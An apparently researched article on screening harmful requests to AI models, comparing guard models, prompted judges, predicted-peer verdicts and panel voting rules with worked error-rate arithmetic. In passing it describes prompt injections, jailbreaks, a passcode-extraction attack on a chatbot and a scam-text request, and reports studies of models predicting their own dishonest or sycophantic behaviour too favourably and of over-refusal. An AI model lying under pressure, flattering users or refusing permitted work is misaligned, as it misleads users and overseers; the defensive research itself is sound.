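# Classifying Harmful Requests with Predicted Peer Verdicts and Panels of Models

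## The classification task and three ways to get a verdict

Companies that offer an AI model to the public usually put a classifier in front of it. The classifier, often a language model itself, labels each user message harmful or benign, and the system blocks messages labelled harmful before the main model answers. A request is harmful if an AI model should not fulfil it under a stated policy.

Classifiers get a fair number of these labels wrong, and training a better one takes time and labelled data. An operator can instead try to get better labels from existing models in two ways. One is to put the same request to several models and combine their verdicts. The other, which takes much less compute, is to ask one model to predict what a group of others would conclude and use that prediction as the label.

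### Requests, answers and attacks

Safety classification covers three tasks that are easy to confuse. A classifier may judge whether the user's request is for something the policy forbids, whether the model's answer contains something the policy forbids, or whether a text is an attempt to manipulate the model. Such an attempt may be a prompt injection, which is text meant to redirect a model from its task, or a jailbreak, which is a message meant to get around its safety training. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) has separate yes-or-no questions for injections, jailbreaks and harmful content, and a text can meet one criterion without the others. For example, a line hidden in a web page that tells a shopping assistant to reply in rhyme is a harmless prompt injection.

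Asking how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password is a harmful request with no trick in it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives this example to separate the request from the answer. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps, so only the second answer is harmful even though the request is the same.

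They gave seven open models about 6,000 prompts and compared each prompt's label with the label on each answer. Over 41,944 pairs, the two labels agreed 50.46% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. Most of the disagreement came from prompts with a malicious label that received safe answers. But only 520 of the 3,178 prompts with a malicious label are plain harmful instructions. The other 84% come from collections of prompt injections, so the 50% figure is better evidence of what happens when a dataset mixes tasks than of how often models answer harmful requests safely.

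An answer also contains evidence that the request lacks. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out that a guard can pass a request and then flag it after reading the model's answer. Much of the research on panels of models concerns answers, so those results are only indirect evidence about requests.

### Why the label needs a policy

The words in a request can be a poor guide to whether it is harmful. When a programmer asks "How do I kill a child process without killing its parent?", the alarming words are standard terms for stopping a running program. A request for "a cheerful text from a grandson who has lost his phone and is writing from a new number; leave out his name so that it suits any family" contains no word that a filter would flag, but a message that suits any family is useful mainly to someone who plans to send it to many grandmothers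 and then ask them for money.

Whether the second request is harmful depends on the policy. It is harmful if the policy forbids help with fraud and lets the classifier infer a purpose from the missing name, but not if the policy forbids only explicit requests for illegal acts. A teacher preparing a lesson on scams might also send the same words.

Classifiers make mistakes on both kinds of request. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of a classifier they had trained. On WildGuardTest, a test set with many disguised requests, the classifier made 205 errors, and 69% of them were harmful requests labelled safe, often because of the cover story. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the errors were split more evenly, and many were false alarms triggered by words that only sounded dangerous.

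Written policies reduce the disagreement but don't end it. The guard model in Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses nine categories, including copyright violation and politically sensitive topics. It also has a third label, "controversial", for content that applications may treat differently. An operator can count controversial requests as harmful (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, the largest version scores 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, by the F1 measure explained below. On Aegis, another test set, it scores higher in strict mode, with 91.4 against 76.0. Within each test set, the model and the requests are the same in both modes, so the swing comes from what the test set's makers counted as harmful. Some policies leave the hard cases to the judge. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives its models a policy for labelling answers that ends with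 an instruction to use common sense on anything the categories don't cover.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Ferrao and colleagues asked people to label difficult requests, which an automatic classifier had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Where several people labelled the same request, their kappa was 0.55, and the human labels matched the dataset's original ones for only 72% of requests. In *DisaBench* (2026), which concerns harms to disabled people, four raters had an agreement coefficient of 0.632 on how harmful prompts were, but an average kappa of 0.31 on whether answers were harmful.

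Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace such disagreement to three causes: raters misunderstand the task, the policy can be read in more than one way, or raters hold different values. They found the first in a dataset where 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although they had been told to judge only the model's reply. Voting can average out lapses of attention, but it can't settle what a vague policy means, because a majority may only show which reading is more common.

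### Counting the errors

A classifier's false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests it labels harmful, and its miss rate is the share of harmful requests it labels safe. Recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, is one minus the miss rate. Measuring any of these requires reference labels that are treated as correct, ideally from people who haven't seen any model's verdict.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests (1%) are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 benign requests. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%, so eleven of every twelve requests it turns away are benign.

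F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 0.15. On a set that is half harmful and half benign, the same classifier has a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.90. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is no help either. It is 90% in both cases, and a filter that labelled all 10,000 requests safe would score 99%.

Guard-model papers such as *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) mostly report F1, with harmful as the positive class, on test sets where harmful items are far more common than in ordinary traffic. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial moderation service, accounts for this difference by also calculating precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of items are harmful.

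The invented classifier is a fair example. *CT0* (2026) describes a fast screening classifier that gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as harmful. The table below shows its rates at two thresholds on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests, all written to mislead. The last three columns apply those rates to the 10,000 requests in the example.

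| Classifier | Recall | False-alarm rate | Catches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| *CT0*, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 89 | 663 | 11.8% |
| *CT0*, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | 96 | 1,604 | 5.6% |

Lowering the threshold catches about seven more harmful requests but adds about 940 false alarms. To reach even 50% precision at 90% recall, a classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%, so a method meant to fix the filter in the worked example has to remove roughly nine in ten of its false alarms.

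A classifier would probably do better on ordinary traffic than in that table, since most benign requests look nothing like harmful ones. Results from a related task, detecting AI agents that an attacker has hijacked, show how large the difference can be. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) holds attacks at 2% of cases and varies the benign ones. One detector's precision is 11.7% when the benign cases are ordinary and 3.9% when they are all hard to tell apart from attacks.

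Still, *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites a comparison on real Polish user traffic in which the smallest Qwen3Guard had a precision of 11.4%, against 77.7% for Bielik Guard, a local competitor. Part of that gap may again come from differences in policy. Qwen3Guard has categories with no Polish counterpart, so some of its "false" alarms could be correct by its own rules.

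### Guard models and prompted judges

Two kinds of model do this work. One is the guard model, which is trained specifically to label requests or answers. Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, was trained on more than 1.19 million examples, with many of the labels taken from votes among several Qwen models. More recent guard models include *GLiGuard* (2026) and the model in *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which reasons from a written policy before giving a label. Wang and colleagues document that guards that reason can give labels that contradict their reasoning. A guard may describe a danger and then label the text safe, or find nothing wrong and still block it.

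A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to give the label, usually with the policy included in the prompt. The distinction between prompted judges and trained classifiers has blurred. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to classify content, but the operator supplies the policy at run time, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* is largely about how to write that policy.

Neither prompted judges nor guard models are clearly better. Ferrao and colleagues averaged F1 over five sets of requests. As prompted judges, GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.782. Among the guard models, Nemotron Safety 4B scored 0.809, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard 0.807 and LlamaGuard 4 0.691. The two commercial judges got a single prompt each, while the open general models got the best of several, so the commercial judges' scores may be a little low. A small model that the researchers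 trained on 1,275 requests with human notes on what each user wanted scored highest, at 0.836.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the same thing. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) measures how often a model labels a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts, and the much bigger gpt-5-thinking for 43.2%. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat a model that reasons from the policy. The one good classifier that any panel has to beat may well be small, specialised and cheap.

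### One verdict, a predicted verdict, or a real panel

In the baseline method, the operator gives a model the policy and the request and asks for the model's own verdict on whether the request is harmful. This takes one model call per request, or 10,000 calls for the example traffic.

For a predicted-peer verdict, the operator instead asks the model, "Five other models will label this request under this policy. Which label will most of them give?" This also takes one call, and none of the five models runs, so the answer is not a second opinion. The same model reads the same request, so any improvement in accuracy over its own verdict must come from the change in the question. The new question may draw on something the model had learned but didn't use in its own verdict, such as the fact that other systems routinely allow questions about killing processes.

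A panel does supply other opinions, but five members need 50,000 calls for the same 10,000 requests, plus a rule for combining their votes. The members can run side by side, so the user waits only for the slowest, but that wait can be long. Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells such filters, report in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that prompted judges are typically 5 to 10 times slower than classifiers. A system that screens answers as well as requests needs a separate model pass for each, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) notes. Operators can save money by using expensive models selectively. OpenAI, for example, first runs small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower reasoning model should assess.

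How much the extra calls help depends on how often the panel members disagree. Oesterling and colleagues had five models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, label answers about drugs and weapons, and every pair disagreed on 10–20% of items. In a panel of three, the majority overturns one member's verdict only when both of the others disagree with it. At those rates, that can happen on at most a fifth of the items, and it helps only when the other two are right.

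*CT0* includes a small test of how much a second model's opinion helps, though the second model takes over the decision instead of voting. When the fast classifier's score falls between 0.3 and 0.7, as it does for about a third of requests, a slower model decides. The combination had 94.4% recall and a 14.8% false-alarm rate, compared with 95.5% and 16.2% for the fast classifier alone at its lower threshold. The test had only 210 benign requests, so these rates amount to 31 and 34 false alarms, and the operator could have got about the same result by moving the threshold. On a smaller sample, the slower model alone caught 96.7% of harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate as the combination.

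## Asking one model what its peers would conclude

To get a predicted-peer verdict, an operator has to decide who the peers are, which policy they apply, what form the model's answer takes and how to turn that answer into a label.

The peers should be models that the operator could run, ideally named ones, because nobody can check a prediction about "most AI systems" against an actual vote. But if a named peer came out after the predicting model's training data ends, the model will have read little or nothing about it and may have to guess how it behaves from older systems.

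The prompt also needs the full text of the operator's policy. Without it, the model may predict what each peer would refuse under its own maker's rules, rather than whether the peer would conclude that the request breaks the operator's policy.

The operator can ask the model for either the label that most peers would give or the number of peers that would label the request "harmful". The table shows the second version next to an ordinary prompt that asks for the model's own verdict, using the message from the supposed grandson.

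| Part of the prompt | Own verdict | Predicted peers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Full text of the policy | The same text |
| Request | "Write a cheerful text from a grandson who has lost his phone..." | The same request |
| Question | "Does this request break the policy?" | "Five other models, named below, will each label this request under this policy. How many of them will label it harmful?" |
| Answer format | "Answer with one word: harmful or benign." | "Answer with a whole number from 0 to 5." |

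The last step is to choose how many predicted "harmful" votes out of five are enough to block a request. Suppose the model predicts 3 for the grandson's message and 0 for the programmer's question about killing a child process. A threshold of 3 imitates a majority vote and blocks the grandson's message. An operator who worries more about false alarms can set the threshold at 4, which lets the message through. A prediction of three votes in five doesn't mean a 60% chance that the request is harmful, because all five voters may be wrong. Requests with reference labels are therefore the best guide to the right threshold.

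The two prompts being compared should differ only in the question and the answer format. Published prompts that ask for a model's own verdict often include additional rules. The one in *SDGO* (2025), for example, tells the model to answer "Harmful" if any part of a text is harmful and "Harmless" only if the text is completely safe. If that prompt were compared with a bare question about peers, any difference in results could come from the any-part rule or from asking about peers.

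No published study appears to have made this comparison on harmful requests and scored both prompts against human labels. The evidence comes from models that predict other things, such as their own refusals, a judge's grade or the answers to factual questions, so applying it to screening requests is an inference.

### Why the new question might help

One advantage of asking for a count from 0 to 5 is that the operator can move the threshold, which a bare label doesn't allow. But the prompt could also get a graded answer by asking the model how likely the request is to break the policy. The peer question is worth asking only if its count separates harmful from benign requests better than that stated likelihood does. On factual questions, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that a model's stated confidence tracks the expected level of agreement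 nearly as strongly as it tracks accuracy. Stated confidence already partly predicts the vote, so asking for that prediction directly may add little.

Asking a model about its peers may also get around its own habit of refusing. Safety training teaches a model to turn down requests that sound dangerous, and that habit may affect how it labels them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, show that a model's answer can depend on whom the question is about. They used nine tests to measure how often models did things like give in to a user's pushback or lie under pressure. They tested nine models under various conditions, three of them both with and without reasoning, and then asked the models to predict the rates. For harmful behaviours, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about "capable AI agents in general".

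Asking models about AI agents in general instead of themselves improved accuracy much less. When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.24 with their measured behaviour, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Their predictions about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.28 with the same behaviour. The average measured behaviour of the other models had a correlation of 0.53, so running other models was far more informative than asking about them. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time, and predicted the same for a capable AI assistant.

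The flattery also concerns the model's own conduct, and a model that labels a stranger's request isn't describing itself, so there may be no such distortion to remove. The newest models in the test, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better than the smaller ones at picking out their own tendencies, but they were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, which is more encouraging for the method.

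*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds more self-knowledge than this. A model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families did. But such self-knowledge would help a model predict itself, and the operator wants it to predict its peers.

The closest available evidence on harmful requests suggests that models can overestimate how often they refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, wrote or collected 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and added paraphrases. Each of four models predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. Gondil compared the prediction with the model's actual response. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, overall and by how often the model refused the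 different wordings of a request.

| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Refused 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Refused 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Refused 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals of its own that did not happen and missed only 3 that did. Llama also overpredicted its refusals, which is why its predictions were so poor for requests that it nearly always answered. GPT-5.2's errors were more balanced, with 45 in one direction and 55 in the other. If models also overpredict their peers' refusals, asking "Would these models refuse?" will produce extra false alarms. Asking which label the peers would give under the policy is safer, because a refusal also depends on each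 peer's training and response style.

Gondil scored these predictions against the model's own behaviour, so a model that wrongly refuses a harmless request is scored as correct if it predicted the refusal. Models often decline one part of a request and help with another, and Gondil counted these partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%.

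Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong for 20.7% of the requests that Gondil had graded "likely harmful", against 9.0% of the "borderline" ones. The models answered nearly all the borderline requests, which made their behaviour easy to predict, but refused the likely harmful ones only 57% of the time. The models' predictions were worst for requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, which are the ones where an operator would most want a second opinion.

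The two Claude models behaved consistently across paraphrases for 87–89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 for 75%. A forecast of five peers' verdicts could still be less sensitive to wording than one model's own verdict, since a phrase that changes one peer's verdict might not change the others'. But the model would have to work out how each peer reacts to the phrase, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does. Research on a similar kind of forecast gives little reason for optimism.

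### When a model projects its own view

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested for this effect in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They used four stories from a classic experiment on people. In one, a class votes on whether students will write their term papers alone or in groups of three. The researchers assigned each model a choice and then asked it what percentage of the public would agree.

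Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would choose to work alone when that was the assigned choice, and 40% when the assigned choice was group work. GPT-4's estimate hardly changed on this story, but it shifted by 20 points on a story about voting for space research. Across the four models and four stories, the shift was statistically significant in 12 of 16 cases.

The size of the shift depended on what else was in the prompt. In a story about whether to sign a form at a supermarket, the assigned choice shifted LLaMA 2's estimate by 1 point, but by 37 points after the researchers added an unrelated passage. A passage arguing against the assigned choice reversed the shift in all four models. Making the model reason first reduced the shift in several cases but not all. A more elaborate routine, in which the model reconsiders its reasoning, increased GPT-4's shift on the supermarket story.

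These models are old, the peers were members of the public, and the stories have no right answer, so the numbers won't carry over to requests, though the mechanism might. If a model's own view biases its forecast of others, the forecast will be least reliable on requests where the model and its peers disagree, which are also the only requests where a predicted peer verdict could improve on the model's own. A model that projects its view completely gives the same label both times, so the operator gains nothing from the new question.

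A model can also appear to predict its peers well when it is only projecting its own verdict onto them. Any two of the models in Oesterling and colleagues' test gave the same label to 80–90% of answers, so a model that gave its own label as its forecast would match another model that often. An operator who finds that a model's predictions match a peer's real labels 88% of the time should check how often the model's own labels match them before crediting the model with skill.

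### How faithful the prediction must be

How accurate a predicted verdict is depends on how often the group is right and on how well the model predicts the group. Call the first rate q and the second a. With only two labels, the predicted verdict is correct in two situations. Either the group is right and the model predicts it correctly, or the group is wrong and the model mispredicts it, which lands on the right label by luck. If the model's mispredictions are independent of the group's mistakes, then:

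accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If a group is right 92% of the time and a model correctly predicts its verdict 95% of the time, the predicted verdicts are right 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878, or 87.8% of the time. A single model that is right 90% of the time does better, even though it is less accurate than the group. To match that model, the predictions would have to agree with the group 97.6% of the time. Perfect predictions would be right 92% of the time, because they would repeat all of the group's mistakes.

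This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Accuracy would be 87% if every misprediction fell on a request the group got right, and 97% if every one fell on a request the group got wrong. It would reach 90% once three in ten mispredictions fell on the 8% of requests that the group gets wrong. That could happen if the model judged those requests better than the group and its own judgement sometimes influenced its forecast, but such a model could just give its own verdict.

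When the peers are wrong more often than right, predicting their verdicts more accurately makes the classifications worse. Suppose all five peers classify a programmer's question about how to "kill a child process" as a threat. A model that predicts their verdicts perfectly will block the question, while a less accurate one might allow it.

Because few requests in ordinary traffic are harmful, even a small share of wrong predictions produces many false alarms. The same formula works for benign requests alone. If the group wrongly flags 1% of them and the model matches the group on 95%, the predicted verdicts have a false-alarm rate of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.9%. Among the 9,900 benign requests of the earlier example, that makes 584 false alarms, against 99 for the group itself. A model would surely match its peers on more than 95% of ordinary benign requests, since most of them are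 plainly harmless. But 50% precision in that example required a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, and to reach it the model would have to match the group on more than 99% of benign requests, even if the group never wrongly flagged one.

It is hard to say how close real models come to such figures, but a study of predicted grades shows that some models predict poorly. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to predict, before answering a question, whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The judge was another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the questions covered medicine, facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university exams. Larger models, especially those that reason before answering, often predicted the grades fairly well. Smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, and some did worse.

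The small models predicted more accurately when the prompt included a "report card" giving the model's most common grade on each set of questions, or when they were trained further on examples labelled with the judge's real grades. The best improvements in prediction accuracy, averaged across the datasets, were 55% with report cards and 52% with training, although neither helped much with programming.

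An operator could also give the model a report card or train it on the peers' real labels. A report card helps partly by giving the model base rates, so that it can recognise a competition problem and predict "bad". A card recording that the peers label 99% of ordinary traffic benign would raise the match rate in the same way, without improving predictions on difficult cases. Training on the peers' real labels could do more, but it requires running the peers on many requests first, and the result is very close to a guard model trained on a panel's votes, such as Qwen3Guard.

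### Forecasting the vote and finding the answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues come closest to testing whether forecasts of other models' answers help find the right answer. They used five open models: Gemma 3 4B, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3. The models answered yes-or-no and true-or-false questions, with 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and 100 each from BoolQ (reading and general knowledge), Com2Sense (common sense) and Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training data ends).

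For each question, the researchers drew 25 answers from each model at each of two temperature settings, which control how random the output is. In separate prompts, they asked the model for its confidence or for the share of respondents it expected to choose an answer. They then combined the 25 answers by taking a plain majority, weighting each vote by stated confidence, weighting it by the answer's predicted popularity, or applying the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the respondents predicted.

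The table averages the paper's results over the models at the higher temperature. Com2Sense has four models, because the results leave out Gemma.

| Questions | One answer | Majority of 25 | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by predicted popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| BoolQ | 72.0% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 71.9% |
| Predict-the-Future | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 49.1% |
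| Com2Sense | 63.7% | 46.4% | 46.1% | 44.2% |

Twenty-five times the computation gave no consistent gain. Weighting by predicted popularity beat the average single answer in 8 of the 19 combinations of model and question set, and the plain majority in 7. On BoolQ, it raised Gemma from 61.0% under the plain majority to 69.9% but lowered the smaller GPT-OSS from 79.9% to 66.9%. With 100 questions or fewer in each set, the margins of error are around ten points either way, so single results like these don't mean much.

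The models answered well under half of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly. The larger GPT-OSS model's majority answer was right 8.7% of the time, so a forecaster that predicted this majority perfectly would be right equally rarely. The questions are unusual, however, because the exam's makers discarded those that leading models of the time could answer.

The Com2Sense results need more caution. For three of the four models, the majority answer is more than 20 points less accurate than a single answer. A drop that large is possible only if, on the questions where its majority is wrong, a model still gives the right answer in about a third or more of its 25 attempts on average. Yet the most common answer changed between the two temperatures for only 1.5% of Com2Sense questions, which is surprisingly few if the votes were that close. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on this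 set, because the other three sets show no consistent gain either.

The paper's most relevant claim is that models predict other models' answers better than they identify the truth. According to Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, predicted vote shares correlated strongly with the real shares, whereas stated confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. The paper gives no correlation coefficients for this, and its charts show one point per model for each set of questions. Screening requires forecasting the vote on a particular question, and a model can be poor at that even if it forecasts the average level of agreement on a set well.

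Even if the claim is right, it doesn't favour predicted-peer verdicts. It suggests that a in the fidelity formula can be high, but it gives no reason to expect a high q. The researchers attribute the poor results of voting to errors that the models share. They also found signs of a common bias when they gave the models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but the choices of several pairs of models were still positively correlated.

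None of this tests the procedure described at the start of this section. The experiments in the table sampled repeated answers from one model and used forecasts to weight real votes. None of them took the forecast majority as the answer. The questions were also about facts, whereas a label for a request depends on a policy that peers may be able to interpret. A predicted-peer prompt could conceivably do better on such labels.

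The paper has since appeared at the ICML 2026 conference under a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. According to its lay summary, which softens the main conclusion slightly, asking many models, or one model many times, "usually" doesn't make answers more truthful. The summary also repeats the first version's suggestion that agreement may still be a useful sign that a question needs checking.

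A screening system could use the predicted count to choose which requests get a closer look. A request with a predicted split of three to two could go to a slower model or a person, and one with a predicted count of five or zero could take the usual route. Gondil's results suggest that how well this works would depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 85% of its refusal predictions the highest confidence, and 98.3% of those were correct. Llama's highest-confidence predictions were correct 76.3% of the time, which was lower than its accuracy over all requests. GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence to 80% of its errors, so sending only the doubtful cases for review would have missed most of its mistakes. This approach would also miss any request on which the model correctly predicts that its peers will all make the same mistake.

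## Rules for combining the votes of several models

An operator who runs a real panel gets several verdicts on each request and has to combine them into one label. If three models each have the same 90% recall and 10% false-alarm rate as the classifier in the earlier example, and their errors are independent, the panel can raise from 10 to nearly 2,700 false alarms in 10,000 requests, depending on the rule used to combine the verdicts.

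### Labels or scores, equal or learned weights

A panel can combine labels or scores. Suppose three guard models give a request scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, and each treats anything above 0.5 as harmful. A majority vote on the labels lets the request pass, two to one, but averaging the scores gives 0.62, so the system blocks it.

The average reflects how close two members were to undecided, which the labels don't show. But a score of 0.95 from one model may mean no more than 0.7 from another, so one overconfident member can pull the average over the threshold. Labels are safer when nobody has checked that the members' scores are comparable, and they are the only option for models that answer with a single word.

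Weighting votes equally requires no reference labels, but it gives an inaccurate model as much influence as an accurate one. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether 3,241 computer programs were correct. The judges' accuracy ranged from 58.5% to 87.2%, and a plain majority vote reached 82.4%, below the best judge. Part of that judge's lead came from leniency, because it rejected only 10.5% of all the programs, of which 80.4% were correct.

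If the operator knows each member's error rates, and the errors are independent, probability theory gives the best weights. A "harmful" vote multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by the member's recall divided by its false-alarm rate. For a member with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, that factor is 9. A "benign" vote from the same member divides the odds by 9.

A much better member, with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, has a factor of 99. It outweighs two ordinary members who disagree with it, because their combined factor is 81. The same two members outweigh one with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, whose factor is 19. So in a panel of three, unequal weights change the result only if one member is far better than the others.

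Learning the weights requires reference labels, and a small set of labels can produce poor weights. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used three cheap open models to grade olympiad proofs as pass or fail. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders 87.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the full set of 1,000, DeepSeek was ahead, with 87.3% agreement to 84.2%. Weights learned from the 200 proofs would probably have favoured GPT-OSS-120B, even though it was less accurate on the full set.

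### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. The assumptions are that every member has the same probability p of choosing correctly, that p is greater than one half, and that the members' errors are independent given the true label. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to reach the correct majority verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is less than one half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be correct.

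The reason is that adding two members to a panel of odd size can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by a margin of one. The new members correct a wrong majority if both are right and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. Corrections are more common than new errors whenever p is above one half.

Independence given the true label means that, among harmful requests, one member's miss makes another member's miss no more likely, and that the same holds for false alarms among benign requests. Members that meet this condition will still agree often, since they all read the same request. Models often violate the condition because they share training data and methods. The jury experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) failed for that reason.

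The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. If the policy is vague, some requests may have no correct classification.

Condorcet used a single p for both kinds of error. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Condorcet jury theorem* points out, this implicitly treats convicting an innocent person as exactly as likely as freeing a guilty one. Classifiers rarely have equal miss and false-alarm rates, so it is better to calculate the two separately. If each of n independent members says "harmful" with probability r, the probability that at least k of them do is:

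P(at least k votes) = Σ C(n, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. Setting r to the members' recall gives the panel's recall, and setting it to their false-alarm rate gives the panel's false-alarm rate. For example, a majority vote of three models, each with 90% recall, catches 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% of harmful requests.

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested this formula on a customer-service chatbot with a secret passcode. Six runs of the same GPT-3.5 model checked each reply to an attack, and the system released the reply if at least four approved. The formula predicted that 2.2% of released replies would leak the passcode, but 3.2% did. A second calculation, which gave each sampled reply its own approval rate, predicted 4.2%.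 The plain formula underestimated the leak rate because it treats all bad replies as equally easy to spot, while those that get four approvals tend to be harder to spot.

### How many votes should flag a request

The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Every member has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and all errors are independent.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Catches | False alarms | Precision |
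|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 27.1% | 100 | 2,683 | 3.6% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 97 | 277 | 26.0% |
| All 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 73 | 10 | 88.0% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 99 | 85 | 53.9% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% | 92 | 5 | 95.3% |

Flagging a request on any one vote would suit a service where one missed request could do grave harm and a flag only triggers a closer look. That second check would have to cover 2,783 requests, more than a quarter of the traffic. Requiring all three votes would suit automatic penalties such as closing an account, where a false alarm does serious harm and other safeguards can catch some of the 27 harmful requests this rule misses. The majority rule would probably suit a general chatbot that refuses flagged requests, though about three in four of the requests it refused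 would still be benign.

If the models' errors were independent, as assumed in the five-member rows, requiring four votes out of five instead of relying on one model would cut false alarms from 990 to 5 and catch slightly more harmful requests. Real panels gain much less from extra members. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that, in scoring sentiment and toxicity, groups of three judges with varied models and prompt settings had about a third less bias than a single judge, and that judges beyond three added little.

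An operator can also look at the margin of each vote. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows that in Condorcet's model the evidence in a verdict depends on the members' competence and the difference between the two sides' votes, not on the size of the panel or the percentage in the majority. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a request flagged by two votes to one has an 8.3% chance of being harmful, as does a request flagged by three votes to two or by a single model used alone. A margin of three, whether from 3–0 or 4–1, gives 88%.

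A majority vote can also be the wrong rule when the members flag few requests. Suppose each of three independent members catches 40% of harmful requests and flags 5% of benign ones. Their majority catches 35.2% of harmful requests, less than a single member, because harmful requests usually get less than half the votes. Flagging a request when at least one member flags it catches 78.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 14.3%.

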